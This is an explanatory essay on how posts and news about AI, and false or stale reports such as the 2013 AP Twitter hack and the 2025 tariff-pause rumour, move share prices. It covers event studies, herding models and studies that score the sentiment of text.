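# Online stories about AI and share prices: information, sentiment and feedback

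## How share prices react to news, and how to tell information from herding

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price moves when investors revise their estimates of those profits or of what they are worth today. Since early 2025, unusually large price moves have repeatedly come just after posts, essays and product announcements about artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its market value in one day in January 2025. Software shares fell after AI product announcements in February 2026, and chip shares sold off together that September.

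Economists can explain such a day in two ways. The post may have contained information from which readers worked out that the company was worth less than they had thought. Or investors may have sold because others were selling, or because a gloomy narrative (a simple story about what will happen to a company or industry, which spreads from person to person) had made them more pessimistic than the known facts justified. Economists call such unjustified optimism or pessimism sentiment.

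Commentators often treat a fall in chip shares as evidence about the future of AI, but it is evidence only if the sellers had relevant information. Information and herding would both produce a sharp fall, heavy trading and an evening headline naming the post as the cause, so telling them apart takes some theory.

### Why a post can rationally move a price

Suppose a company will pay its owners $4 a share next year, investors expect that payment to grow by 4 per cent a year for ever, and they want a return of 8 per cent on their money. The textbook formula divides the payment by the gap between the required return and the growth rate:

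price = 4 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $100

Now an engineer posts a convincing demonstration that a cheaper method does the same work as the company's product, and investors cut their growth forecast from 4 to 3.5 per cent. The price drops to 4 / 0.045, or about $89. This 11 per cent fall is the correct response even though the company has not lost a customer or missed a payment.

Shares in fast-growing companies are even more sensitive to expected growth. A share that pays $2, with expected growth of 6 per cent, also costs $100 at a required return of 8 per cent. The same half-point cut in growth lowers its price to $80. Much of the value of AI companies lies in profits that investors expect many years from now, so small changes in those expectations can justify large price moves today. A fall in a company's share price before anything has happened to its sales is therefore poor evidence that its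 shareholders panicked.

In the formula, the price also falls if investors want a higher return. If they become nervous and want 8.5 per cent instead of 8, the $100 share again falls to $89, with no change in anyone's profit forecast. The price alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the profit forecast or the required return changed.

### Measuring the reaction

On a day when the whole market drops, most shares drop with it, so a researcher first has to work out how much of a move belonged to the company at all. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, described the standard method, the event study, which measures an event's effect on the value of firms from share prices in a short window around it. Its basic quantity is the abnormal return:

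abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. The researcher estimates both by fitting a straight line to past daily returns from an estimation window that ends before the event window begins. If the windows overlapped, returns from the event would contaminate the estimate of normal returns, according to EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies*.

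Suppose a share has an alpha of 0.1 per cent and a beta of 1.5. If the market falls by 2 per cent in a day, the share's expected return is 0.1 − 3.0 = −2.9 per cent. If the share falls by 8 per cent, its abnormal return is −8 + 2.9 = −5.1 per cent. If its unexplained daily moves normally have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this fall is about two and a half standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

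*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) recommends keeping the event window as short as possible and using the day the market first learns of the event as the event date. That day is fairly easy to identify for a merger announcement, but harder for an online story. A technical report may circulate among engineers for a week before a popular post brings it to investors, and the researcher must then choose between the day the facts came out and the day people noticed them. Choosing the later date because the price moved that day comes close to assuming that the post moved the price, which is what the study is meant to test.

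A short window also limits confounding news, meaning other news in the window that could explain the move. Subtracting the market's return removes only the effect of news that affects all shares in proportion to their betas. If a government restricts chip exports on the morning a gloomy post about chips goes viral, the effect of the restriction stays in chip makers' abnormal returns and looks like the effect of the post.

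Very large companies cause a further problem because they make up a significant part of the market index used as the benchmark. If a company with a 7 per cent weight in the index falls by 17 per cent, it takes 1.2 per cent off the index by itself, and the calculation then counts part of the company's own fall as a market move. Thirty chip makers falling on the same morning are also closer to one independent observation than to thirty.

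A deeper limitation is that MacKinlay justifies the method by assuming a rational market, in which prices reflect the effects of an event immediately. That assumption is reasonable for estimating what a merger is worth, but here the dispute is about whether the reaction is rational. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online textbook, aptly calls abnormal returns "a descriptive object", because they show how much investors marked a share down but not why they did it or whether they were right.

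### Why a wrong price can last

The traditional defence of market prices relies on the idea that when investors overreact to a story, better-informed traders should profit by trading against them. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders*, by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, sets out and then disputes the argument that misinformed traders who move prices must be buying high and selling low, and so lose money and eventually disappear.

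Noise traders are investors who trade on something that carries no information about value. Their important feature in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) is that nobody can predict what they will believe next. If a share is worth $100 and a frightening story has pushed its price down to $80, an investor who knows the true value can buy at $80. But the investor must sell at some point, and the believers in the story may be even more frightened by then. If the price is $65 on the day the investor needs the money, the investor loses $15 a share despite knowing the true value. Rational traders foresee this risk and bet cautiously, so the price can stay far from the share's value even when the value itself carries no risk.

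De Long and colleagues also show that noise traders need not lose in the model. They can earn a higher expected return than rational investors because they hold a disproportionate amount of the risk that they themselves create. Prices in the model swing more than values do and later drift back.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why traders can fail to correct a wrong price. Arbitrage here means buying shares that are too cheap and selling those that are too expensive until the price is right. In practice, unlike in textbooks, it requires capital and involves risk, and a small number of specialists do it with other people's money. Suppose a fund thinks a fashionable share trading at $100 is worth $60. It sells the share short, which means it borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less. The price then rises to $140. The fund now has a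 better case for the trade, since the gap between the price and its estimate has doubled, but its clients see a loss of $40 a share and ask for their money back. To repay them, the fund has to buy the shares at $140, which pushes the price up further. Correction can therefore fail just when the price is furthest from the value. Economists call such costs and risks the limits to arbitrage.

Some traders have found a way round the limits to arbitrage. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage*, by Ljungqvist and Qian, describes small investors with little capital who spent heavily on investigating overvalued companies and then published their evidence. Other shareholders read it and sold, so the investors did not need enough money to move the price themselves. A post by someone who profits if a share price falls may therefore contain real research, and the author's financial interest is a reason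 to check the evidence but not enough reason to dismiss it.

### Copying at a fixed price

Noise traders have no useful information. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how even sensible people who each hold some real information can be wrong as a group.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to buy an asset that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, at a fixed price of 1/2. Each person gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right two times in three. They also see what everyone before them did, but not what signals those people had.

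The first person buys if their signal is good, because the chance that the asset is good is then 2/3. The second person sees this purchase and can infer that the first signal was good. If the second signal is also good, the chance rises to 4/5 and the second person buys. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out and the chance is 1/2. We assume that people who are indifferent follow their own signal, so the second person then stays out.

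Now suppose that both have bought and the third person has a bad signal. Two good signals and one bad one amount to a single good signal, so the chance that the asset is good is still 2/3. The third person buys because this is more than the price of 1/2. They would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from the purchase, is in the same position, and buys too. This is an information cascade, a sequence in which each person rationally ignores their own information and copies those before them. Even a million more purchases would add nothing to what the crowd learned from the first two.

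In the original version, indifferent people toss a coin. Two purchases are then slightly weaker evidence, because the second buyer may have had a bad signal and bought because of the toss. The third person's estimate is 5/9 instead of 2/3, which is still high enough to buy.

Cascades start early and are often wrong. With the coin toss, the chance that none has begun after ten people is about one in 1,800. The formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this research (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), gives the crowd a 71 per cent chance of ending up right, compared with 67 per cent for a person acting alone on one signal. If people could see each other's signals instead of only their actions, they would almost certainly get it right in the end.

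Two further results in the review are useful for thinking about posts by well-known people. First, if the first person's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person defers to it, and a cascade starts immediately, based on one opinion. Second, cascades are fragile, because even after a thousand purchases the evidence amounts to only two good signals. One public piece of bad news, no more accurate than a single private signal, brings the crowd's estimate back from 4/5 to 2/3. The next person with a bad signal is then at 1/2 again and stays out.

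Even the possibility that an asset's value has changed can make the crowd reverse. In one example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the value is redrawn after the hundredth person, so the probability that it flips is 5 per cent. The probability that the crowd reverses is just over 9 per cent.

### What changes when the price moves

All of this assumed a fixed price, which is reasonable for choosing a restaurant but not for buying shares. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, let the price respond to trading. Suppose a market maker, the dealer who quotes prices, always sets the price at the value implied by the trades so far. (The small gap between buying and selling prices does not affect the point.) The table follows a person with a bad signal.

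| Purchases so far | Chance of a good asset, from the trades alone | The same, after adding a bad signal | Decision at a fixed price of 1/2 | Decision at a price that adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/3 | Stays out | Sells at 1/2 |
| One | 2/3 | 1/2 | Indifferent | Sells at 2/3 |
| Two | 4/5 | 2/3 | Buys | Sells at 4/5 |

After two purchases the price is 4/5. The third person still puts the chance at 2/3, which is now below the price, so they sell. Someone with a good signal would put the chance at 8/9 and buy. Each trade therefore reveals the signal behind it, and no cascade starts. The price already reflects the earlier buyers' information, so there is no profit in copying them.

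That result is a strong argument against casual talk of herds, and it holds when traders are uncertain only about whether a known shock was good or bad for the company. In Avery and Zemsky's model, herding occurs again when traders are also uncertain whether any shock has happened.

In a simple example, an asset keeps a value of 1/2 unless something has happened, and the market maker initially puts the chance of that at 28 per cent. Traders buy or sell at random if nothing has happened. If something has, they all know it, and each has a signal about whether it is good or bad for the asset. After two purchases, the market maker still thinks they may well be random and raises the price only to about 0.59. A third trader who knows that something has happened treats the purchases as evidence that the asset is good. Even with a bad signal, this trader puts the chance of a good asset at 2/3, which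 is above 0.59, and so herds by buying against their own information. Further purchases convince the market maker that something has happened, the price climbs towards 4/5, and the herding dies out.

Herding of this kind requires a price that hardly moves, so it does little damage and cannot explain a crash. Palazzo (2011), in the lecture slides *Herding in Financial Markets*, reports Avery and Zemsky's upper limit on how far the price can move during a herding spell. The limit shrinks as informed traders become fewer or their signals poorer. To produce larger pricing errors, Avery and Zemsky had to add a third uncertainty, about the quality of the traders' information. If the market maker cannot tell whether a wave of selling comes from experts or from people who know little, the price can be badly wrong for a while, though in their examples this happens only under rather extreme assumptions.

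Later theorists disputed that last part. In Park and Sabourian's work, which Palazzo also summarises, the traders who herd are those whose signal makes both extreme outcomes more likely and the middle one less likely. The signal tells them that something big has happened, but gives only a weak indication of whether it is good or bad. Such herds can sustain themselves and move prices a long way under ordinary assumptions. A striking AI demonstration seems to give many investors roughly this kind of signal about, say, a software company.

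Professional investors may also copy others to protect their careers. In a model by Dasgupta and Prat, fund managers want to look well informed. Once the price is extreme enough, they trade with the majority regardless of their own information, because they would lose their reputation if they alone were wrong. Their trades then stop adding information to the price, which never reaches the true value. But this motive makes prices less volatile, so it explains lasting mispricing better than a sudden fall.

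### Herding in real trades

Herding is hard to detect in trading data because no database records investors' private information. Many studies have measured whether fund managers buy and sell the same shares at the same time. Cipriani and Guarino (2015), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, point out that such clustering may be "spurious", because people who react separately to one public announcement also trade together. Investors who all sell after reading the same post are herding only if their own information gave them reason to hold and they sold because others did.

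Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by fitting a version of Avery and Zemsky's model to real trades. Using every purchase and sale of shares in Ashland Inc., listed on the New York Stock Exchange, over the 252 trading days of 1995, they estimated the parameter values that made the observed order of trades most likely. The order matters because herding makes a purchase more probable after a run of purchases. They clearly rejected a simpler model in which informed traders are always right and so only the daily totals matter.

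They estimated that private information arrived on 28 per cent of days (the figure used in the example above), that 42 per cent of traders on those days were informed, and that informed traders had the wrong signal 39 per cent of the time. On an average day with news, 2 per cent of informed traders with a bad signal would have bought anyway, and 4 per cent of those with a good signal would have sold. The highest daily figures were 11 per cent for buying and 29 per cent for selling. In the working-paper version (Cipriani and Guarino, 2012), a spell of herding typically lasted about 25 minutes, and the longest lasted more than five hours.

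They simulated the fitted model with and without herding to measure its effect on prices. The price differed by 4 per cent of the asset's expected value on average, and by 10 per cent on days with news. But Ashland's actual share price had a daily standard deviation of only 1 per cent, so a typical error of 10 per cent looks more like a product of the model than something a shareholder would have noticed. The model also assumes that everyone knows the true value by the next morning, which rules out errors that last for weeks.

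Still, this is one of the few estimates that separates herding from a shared reaction to news, and it suggests that herding is real, usually minor and occasionally severe. The paper reports broadly similar results for other shares. It is uncertain how far these results apply to viral posts, because the model includes trades and private signals but no public messages. A viral post can reach many people at once and move the price before anyone trades.

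### Four tests

Nobody can observe traders' private signals in a particular case, and few people will fit a model to the trades, so most people have to rely on indirect evidence. Four tests are useful: whether the content was new, whether the pattern of rises and falls fits the story, whether the price move reversed, and how profits and demand later changed.

In a well-functioning market, share prices already reflect facts that have been public for weeks, so information is a weak explanation for a fall that follows a post merely repeating them. But a post can add information by combining known figures in a calculation nobody had done. An old argument can also become informative when someone with a good record endorses it. And if ten million people have read a post, some of them may sell because of it, so a shareholder who thinks it is nonsense may sensibly sell first. Even when a post contains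 new information, the price reaction may be out of proportion to it.

Researchers can also look at the cross-section of returns, meaning which securities rose and which fell in the same period. If investors read online that AI will need fewer chips, shares in chip makers and their suppliers should fall, shares in companies that buy a lot of computing should hold steady or rise, and supermarket shares should not move. A fall that spreads to companies with no connection beyond an AI label looks more like herding. A good fit shows that investors were acting on the story, but it is weak evidence that the story was right, because people who believe a false story sell the same shares as people who believe a true one. A poor fit does not prove herding either, since a fund that needs cash sells whatever it can. Researchers can also bias the test unintentionally, because a vague story will fit almost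 any pattern once they have seen the prices.

A reversal is a later move that undoes the first reaction. De Long and colleagues' model predicts one when noise traders have pushed a price away from its value. A quick rebound is therefore evidence of panic, but not the proof many people take it for. Good news may have arrived in the meantime. A strong earnings report two weeks later, for example, can lift a share back to its old price even if what people knew on the day of the first fall entirely justified it. A rebound can also happen by chance. A share whose daily moves have a standard deviation of 3 per cent will gain 10 per cent or more over ten trading days about one time in seven, even with no error to correct. The absence of a reversal does not prove the sellers right either, because the limits to arbitrage allow a wrong price to persist.

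People rely most on later profits and demand, which are less decisive evidence than they seem because a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. In the cascade example, someone who has seen two good signals is right to put the chance of a good asset at 4/5, but the asset will still be bad one time in five.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether sellers were responding to information or to fear. Suppose chip shares fall after a story about falling chip demand. On a charitable view of the sellers, the facts supported a 30 per cent chance of a slump. On a harsh view, the facts supported only 10 per cent, and the rest was fear. Suppose also that each view starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and that a year later demand is booming. That outcome had a probability of 70 per cent on the charitable view and 90 per cent on the harsh one. The boom may make the sellers look foolish, but by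 Bayes' rule it lowers the probability of the charitable view only from 50 per cent to 44 per cent.

Share prices may also affect the outcome investors are trying to predict. A company that pays for its data centres by selling new shares may cut its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) if its share price falls far enough. Demand for chips would then weaken partly because investors expected it to.

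## Share price moves caused by old or false reports

Most online stories about AI mix known facts with new arguments, so it is hard to say how much of their content is new. Some reports contain no new facts, because everything in them was already public or because nothing in them was true. If a share price moves after such a report, no new fact about the company can explain the move.

If a share price jumps on facts that had been public for months, investors either neglected those facts earlier or are overrating them now. A fall caused by a convincing false report does not necessarily show either mistake, because investors may have believed a source that is usually right.

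### EntreMed and the front page

On Sunday 3 May 1998, The New York Times ran a front-page article about two experimental cancer drugs, angiostatin and endostatin. The drugs cut off a tumour's blood supply, and they had made large tumours in mice shrink and then disappear. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, was developing them.

Huberman and Regev, in *Speculating on a Cure of Cancer*, traced EntreMed's share price. The shares closed at $12.06 on Friday, opened at $85 on Monday and closed that day near $52, 39 per cent below the opening price. Monday's trading volume was more than 400 times its normal level. The company's market value rose by $509 million that day, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998).

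The endostatin results were more than five months old. Nature had published them in November 1997, and several newspapers, including the Times itself, had covered them. The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* reported that EntreMed's shares rose 28 per cent to $15.25 on the day of that publication, so they had been at about $11.90 before it. By the Friday before the front-page article, they were back at almost exactly that price. Investors seem to have been excited by the results only briefly.

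EntreMed's finance chief, Nelson Campbell, told the same newspaper that the shares, which had just quadrupled, had soared because more people now knew about the research, not because of any new findings. Economists would say the article raised attention, meaning the number of people reading, posting or searching about a security, whatever their opinion of it.

EntreMed's small number of shares made the effect larger. It had just over 12 million, and its directors owned about a third of them, according to Medical Economics. That left roughly 8 million for everyone else, and more than 9 million were traded on Tuesday. Daily volume did not drop below a million until 13 May.

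A leading scientific journal had already endorsed the results by publishing them, which moved the share price by about $3. Some of the people who bought after the newspaper story can be defended, because a respected newspaper had put it on the front page with optimistic quotations from scientists. But it is hard to see why a newspaper editor's judgement should be worth another $40.

The rise also spread to other biotechnology shares. If readers had concluded that EntreMed was about to own a cure for cancer, that would have been bad news for companies with competing cancer drugs. The general rise makes more sense if people had become enthusiastic about biotechnology as a whole.

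EntreMed's share price stayed up, which is the hardest fact to explain for anyone who expects markets to correct such moves quickly. Huberman and Regev found that the stock closed above $30 in the two weeks after the article. Even at $30, someone who had held shares since the previous Friday still had 45 per cent of Monday's gain.

### Old news across many companies

People remember the EntreMed case because it was extreme, so it is weak evidence of how investors usually treat old news. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, studied how investors responded to old news across many firms. He measured how stale a story was by how closely its text resembled the previous ten stories about the same firm.

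Share prices responded less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors partly recognise old news. But they still overreacted to it, because shares that moved on the day of a stale story tended to move the opposite way over the following week. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversals were larger in shares where these investors were especially active.

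Textual similarity is a rough measure of novelty. A story reporting that a regulator has rejected a drug may repeat nearly all the words of earlier stories about the application, even though the rejection is decisive news. Tetlock's method would count the story as stale, although there is no reason to expect the price move to reverse. Such errors probably make the measured overreaction smaller than the true one.

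Articles on the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for professional investors, move share prices more when they combine material from several earlier stories than when they are plain reprints. These moves are also more likely to reverse over the following week. Investors have become better over the years at ignoring reprints, but not recombinations. Many popular essays about AI combine earlier material in this way.

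A case from March 2026 shows that this is difficult to apply to AI. On Tuesday 24 March, Google announced TurboQuant, a method that greatly reduces the working memory an AI model needs while it runs. *Google's TurboQuant breakthrough is rattling memory chip stocks* (2026) recorded falls that week in the shares of three memory chip makers, with Samsung down nearly 5 per cent and SK Hynix and Japan's Kioxia down about 6 per cent. But Google's researchers had posted their paper on the method in April 2025, so specialists had had eleven months to read it.

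This looks like the reverse of the EntreMed case, but the evidence is weaker. An article on the trading platform Webull noted that shares in Micron, an American memory maker, had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost more than 20 per cent. The decline had therefore begun before the announcement, so something else must explain at least the first part. Google's decision to promote the method may also have given investors new information, because it suggested that the company thought the method was useful in practice.

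### False reports about public events

Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency on 23 April 2013. At 1:07 p.m. in New York they posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 1 per cent in the next three minutes, from 14,698 to 14,555, according to CBS New York's *Associated Press Twitter Account Hack Sends Dow Plunging Briefly* (2013). The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the report was false, and by 1:18 the market had recovered. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, quoted a Reuters estimate that the fall had briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500, a broader index.

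On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread online with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent shortly after 10 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called the picture possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market, though nobody had established where it came from.

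The picture reached Twitter at 10:06, according to the AI Incident Database, and Anadolu Agency (2023) reported that the index was back in positive territory by 10:11. Kertscher noted in a fact check that the local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30. If these times are right, traders did not wait for an official denial. They could already see reasons to doubt the picture. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed out that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted a photograph or claimed to have seen the explosion.

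Pat O'Hare, an analyst quoted by the Deccan Herald, thought the fall was too small for such bad news. The simplest explanation is that few traders believed the report. Suppose a real bomb at the Pentagon would take 3 per cent off the index. If traders put the chance that the report was true at 10 per cent, the index should fall by 0.3 per cent until they know more. On the same assumption, the 1 per cent fall in 2013 would mean traders put the chance at one in three, which was reasonable for a message from the AP's own account. A brief reaction to a false report can therefore be rational.

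The false report of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. President Trump had announced tariffs on many countries the week before, and the S&P 500 opened down 4.7 per cent. That morning a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett said only that the president would decide. The timeline below combines CNN's *How Actual 'Fake News' on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

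| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Hassett gives his non-committal answer |
| 10:08 | Start of ten minutes in which the S&P 500 gains $2.4 trillion |
| 10:09 | Trading desks circulate a headline about a pause, according to the X account Hammer Capital |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, with about 1,000 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
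| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with more than 800,000 followers, repeats it |
| 10:15 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC read it out |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert citing CNBC |
| 10:41 | The index has lost $2.5 trillion again after a White House denial |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its alert |

Many accounts of that day attribute the surge to a post on X, but going by times to the minute, the surge appears to have begun about three minutes before the first known post. If Hammer Capital was telling the truth, it was repeating something professional traders had already acted on.

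The sourcing was also circular. Walter Bloomberg named Reuters as his source, although the Reuters alert came six minutes after his post. Hammer Capital named Reuters and CNBC, although both had published the headline after it did. By 10:20 a trader could count four sources for the headline, but all four seem to trace back to what Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described as one person's misreading of Hassett. As in an information cascade, the number of people repeating the claim was almost no guide to whether it was true.

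Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that corrections on social media lag far behind rumours. Share prices corrected faster that morning. A fairly small number of well-informed traders can correct a price, whereas stopping a rumour means reaching most of the people who heard it.

The report was false when the buyers acted on it, but two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, excluding China.

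### False reports about companies

Prices recover less fully when a rumour concerns a single company. On 24 May 2023, two days after the Pentagon picture, shares in the Chinese AI company iFlytek fell by more than 9 per cent during the day and closed 4.26 per cent lower. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article*, retail investors blamed an online article alleging that the company illegally collected users' data for its AI research, and both they and iFlytek said a chatbot had written it. Caixin Global's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) reported that the chatbot had been prompted to write a warning of major risks for iFlytek.

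About half of the day's fall had disappeared by the close, but the rest lasted longer. The shares ended Friday at 56.63 yuan, about 4 per cent below their pre-rumour price of roughly 59.10. Other causes may have contributed, since these figures are not adjusted for the market's overall movement and the shares had risen by more than 70 per cent since January. Some investors may also have doubted the denial, because outsiders cannot easily check whether a company handles personal data properly.

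Shares in Lucid, an American maker of electric cars, fell by about 40 per cent in July 2026 after a blog reported that a consultancy was reviewing options for the company that included bankruptcy (Popa, 2026, *Lucid shares plunged 40% on a bankruptcy rumour from an EV blog*). Lucid denied the report hours later, and the shares finished the day down 16 per cent. A company that really was preparing for bankruptcy might well have issued the same denial, so the partial recovery is not surprising.

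Research summarised by University of Colorado Boulder (2025) found that firms with less transparent financial reporting are more vulnerable to false stories. In the example it gave, a 2018 report accused a company of fabricating an amount equal to 310 per cent of its previous year's earnings, and the shares fell more than 40 per cent in a day.

Such stories are also becoming easier to produce. In November 2026 a British shareholder, Christopher Woolcott, admitted forging the documents and identities behind a £154 million takeover bid for the oil company Touchstone Exploration. He used guidance from ChatGPT and hoped to double the value of his holding, worth nearly £70,000, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026).

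Cases like these attract notice because the price moved. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, used a less selective sample of 171 articles that Rick Pearson, an industry whistle-blower, had found by working undercover. In them, twenty authors had knowingly published false information about 47 companies on financial websites. In April 2017 the SEC, the US financial regulator, announced fraud charges over paid-for articles of this kind.

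Kogan and colleagues compared the false articles with genuine ones published on the same platform at the same time. In the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume rose by more than 50 per cent relative to the genuine articles, mostly in the smallest companies. The false articles were usually positive, and among the smallest tenth of firms they were associated with an average price rise of 8 per cent over six months. Over a year, the shares lost the whole gain and ended 2.5 per cent below their starting price.

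The articles may not have caused all of that rise. The companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time as the articles, and Kogan and colleagues found signs that insiders had positioned themselves to profit. Their estimate is better read as the effect of a whole promotional campaign. They also ran software for detecting deceptive language on about 350,000 other articles and found a similar but much weaker price pattern among small firms, and no effect on the prices of large firms.

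*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same SEC crackdown. It finds that false articles on the investment website Seeking Alpha attracted more attention than genuine ones, but that the market appeared to price them correctly. Because there are so few proven fakes, this result may well depend on which genuine articles researchers compare them with. Pricing can also look accurate on average across many firms even if the smallest are badly mispriced for months.

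After the SEC's investigation became public, readers grew more suspicious of articles but no better at identifying false ones. The words "fake" and "fraud" became more common in comments, but their presence did not help to predict which articles were false. Trading volume after articles on these platforms, including honest ones, fell by 5.2 per cent. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, the version published in 2023, reports a fall of 23.5 per cent for small firms. The decline affected small companies that had done nothing wrong. Trading on company filings and on articles in The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times did not decline in the same way, so a general loss of interest in news is an unlikely explanation.

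### Why some of these moves last

The false White House report affected prices for about ten minutes, while the false articles about small companies affected them for about a year. The main difference is how long it takes to check the claim. Reporters could see within minutes that the White House was intact, but a tiny company's finances become clearer only as it publishes its results.

Nobody could refute the EntreMed article, because it was broadly true. The drugs had worked in mice. But the value of the shares depended on whether they would work in people, and CNNfn warned that day that a commercial version could be more than ten years away. Suppose the shares would be worth $400 if the drugs succeeded and $3 if they failed. The Friday price of $12 then implies a 2 per cent chance of success, and a price of $30 implies 7 per cent. No experiment finished in May 1998 could have shown that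 7 per cent was too high.

The time needed to check a story also determines who will bet against it. A trader who bought shares at 1:10 p.m. on the day of the AP hack had a profit eight minutes later. Someone who sold EntreMed short at $30 might have had to wait years for proof, which is long enough for the limits to arbitrage to matter.

These reports are also a selected sample. We know they were false because somebody exposed them, and the easiest to expose are those that can be disproved quickly. A false claim that nobody disproved would not appear in any list of false reports, and its effect on the price might never reverse.

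Claims about AI vary in the same way. iFlytek could deny a specific allegation within hours, even if not everyone believed the denial. But no company or official can settle that quickly whether better compression will reduce demand for memory chips, since cheaper AI may also lead people to use much more of it. Shares can therefore stay down for weeks after a forecast of lower demand, whether or not the forecast is right.

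## What studies of millions of posts say about later returns

Economists have studied how posts usually affect share prices by collecting every message on a website over months or years, scoring the tone of each with software, and checking how prices moved afterward.

Studies of millions of posts mostly find small effects on later returns. When the tone of news or posts about a company changes noticeably, the return on its shares the next day typically differs by less than a tenth of a per cent. Researchers then check whether the price move reverses, which would suggest that it reflected a temporary mood instead of information.

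### Turning text into a score

In these studies, sentiment means the tone measured in a text, whether or not the facts justify that tone. The oldest way to measure it is with a word list. In the sentence "profits fell and the outlook is weak", a typical list would mark two of the seven words, "fell" and "weak", as negative, which gives a score of 2/7, or 29 per cent. The researcher then averages the scores of all the texts about a company on a given day.

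Word lists take little computing power and are easy to check, but they ignore context. Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, give the example of an anxious Twitter user who wrote of someone else, "He's more composed than I am". Counting calm words would score the writer as calm because the post contains "composed". General-purpose lists also cause errors in finance, where words they treat as negative, such as "liability" and "tax", are ordinary bookkeeping terms. Many researchers now use a list for financial texts that the economists Loughran and McDonald published in 2011.

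Software can also learn from examples which words suggest buying or selling. In a method called Naive Bayes, people sort a sample of messages into "buy" and "sell" piles, and the software counts how often each word occurs in each pile. Suppose the piles are the same size, and "undervalued" is three times as common in the buy pile as in the sell pile, while "dilution" is half as common. A new message containing both words then has odds of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to 1 of being a buy message, which is a 60 per cent chance. The method is called naive because it treats each word as separate evidence, so "not undervalued" looks almost as positive as "undervalued".

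Language models such as ChatGPT handle negation and slang much better, and a researcher can ask them why a writer is optimistic as well as how optimistic. Their main drawback is look-ahead bias. If a model was trained on text up to 2021, its training data may include what happened to a company after someone wrote about it in 2006. The model's score for the 2006 text may then reflect information that no trader had at the time.

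None of these methods establishes whether posts move share prices. Suppose a company reports poor profits at 8 a.m., its shares fall 6 per cent, and 5,000 people complain about it online. The complaints will coincide with the fall even if no trader reads them. *News or Noise?*, by Tumarkin and Whitelaw (2001), found that on busy days on the message board RagingBull, changes in posters' opinions of internet shares went together with abnormal returns, but the messages did not help to predict later returns.

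Researchers therefore usually test whether today's posts predict tomorrow's return, after allowing for today's return and other news. This is better, but it can miss valuable facts that people trade on within minutes, because the price has already adjusted by the next day. In *The price impact of tweets*, Yang, Fernandez-Perez and Indriawan instead studied price changes within the trading day. They found that buying pushed prices up more when the number of tweets and their sentiment were rising.

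### Message boards and a newspaper column

Antweiler and Frank (2004), in *Is All That Talk Just Noise?*, studied the message boards where Americans discussed shares as the dot-com boom ended. According to their 2001 working paper, the sample was 1,559,621 messages posted in 2000 about 45 large companies, 30 from the Dow Jones Industrial Average and 15 from an index of internet companies. They labelled 1,000 messages by hand as buy, hold or sell, and used them to train Naive Bayes and one other program to label the rest.

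The posts did not help readers avoid the crash. Posters stayed more bullish about the internet companies than about the Dow companies throughout the year, even though the internet index fell by more than 40 per cent and the Dow by about 5 per cent. In the working paper, the messages had no special ability to forecast returns. The published version reports a statistically significant but economically small effect on returns.

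The messages were better at predicting how much people would trade. More messages than usual were followed by higher trading volume and larger price swings, even when Antweiler and Frank allowed for articles in The Wall Street Journal. The increase was strongest in small trades, which suggests that the posters were mostly private investors discussing trades they were about to make. Disagreement among them also went with heavier trading, as one might expect, since buyers and sellers often disagree about what a share is worth.

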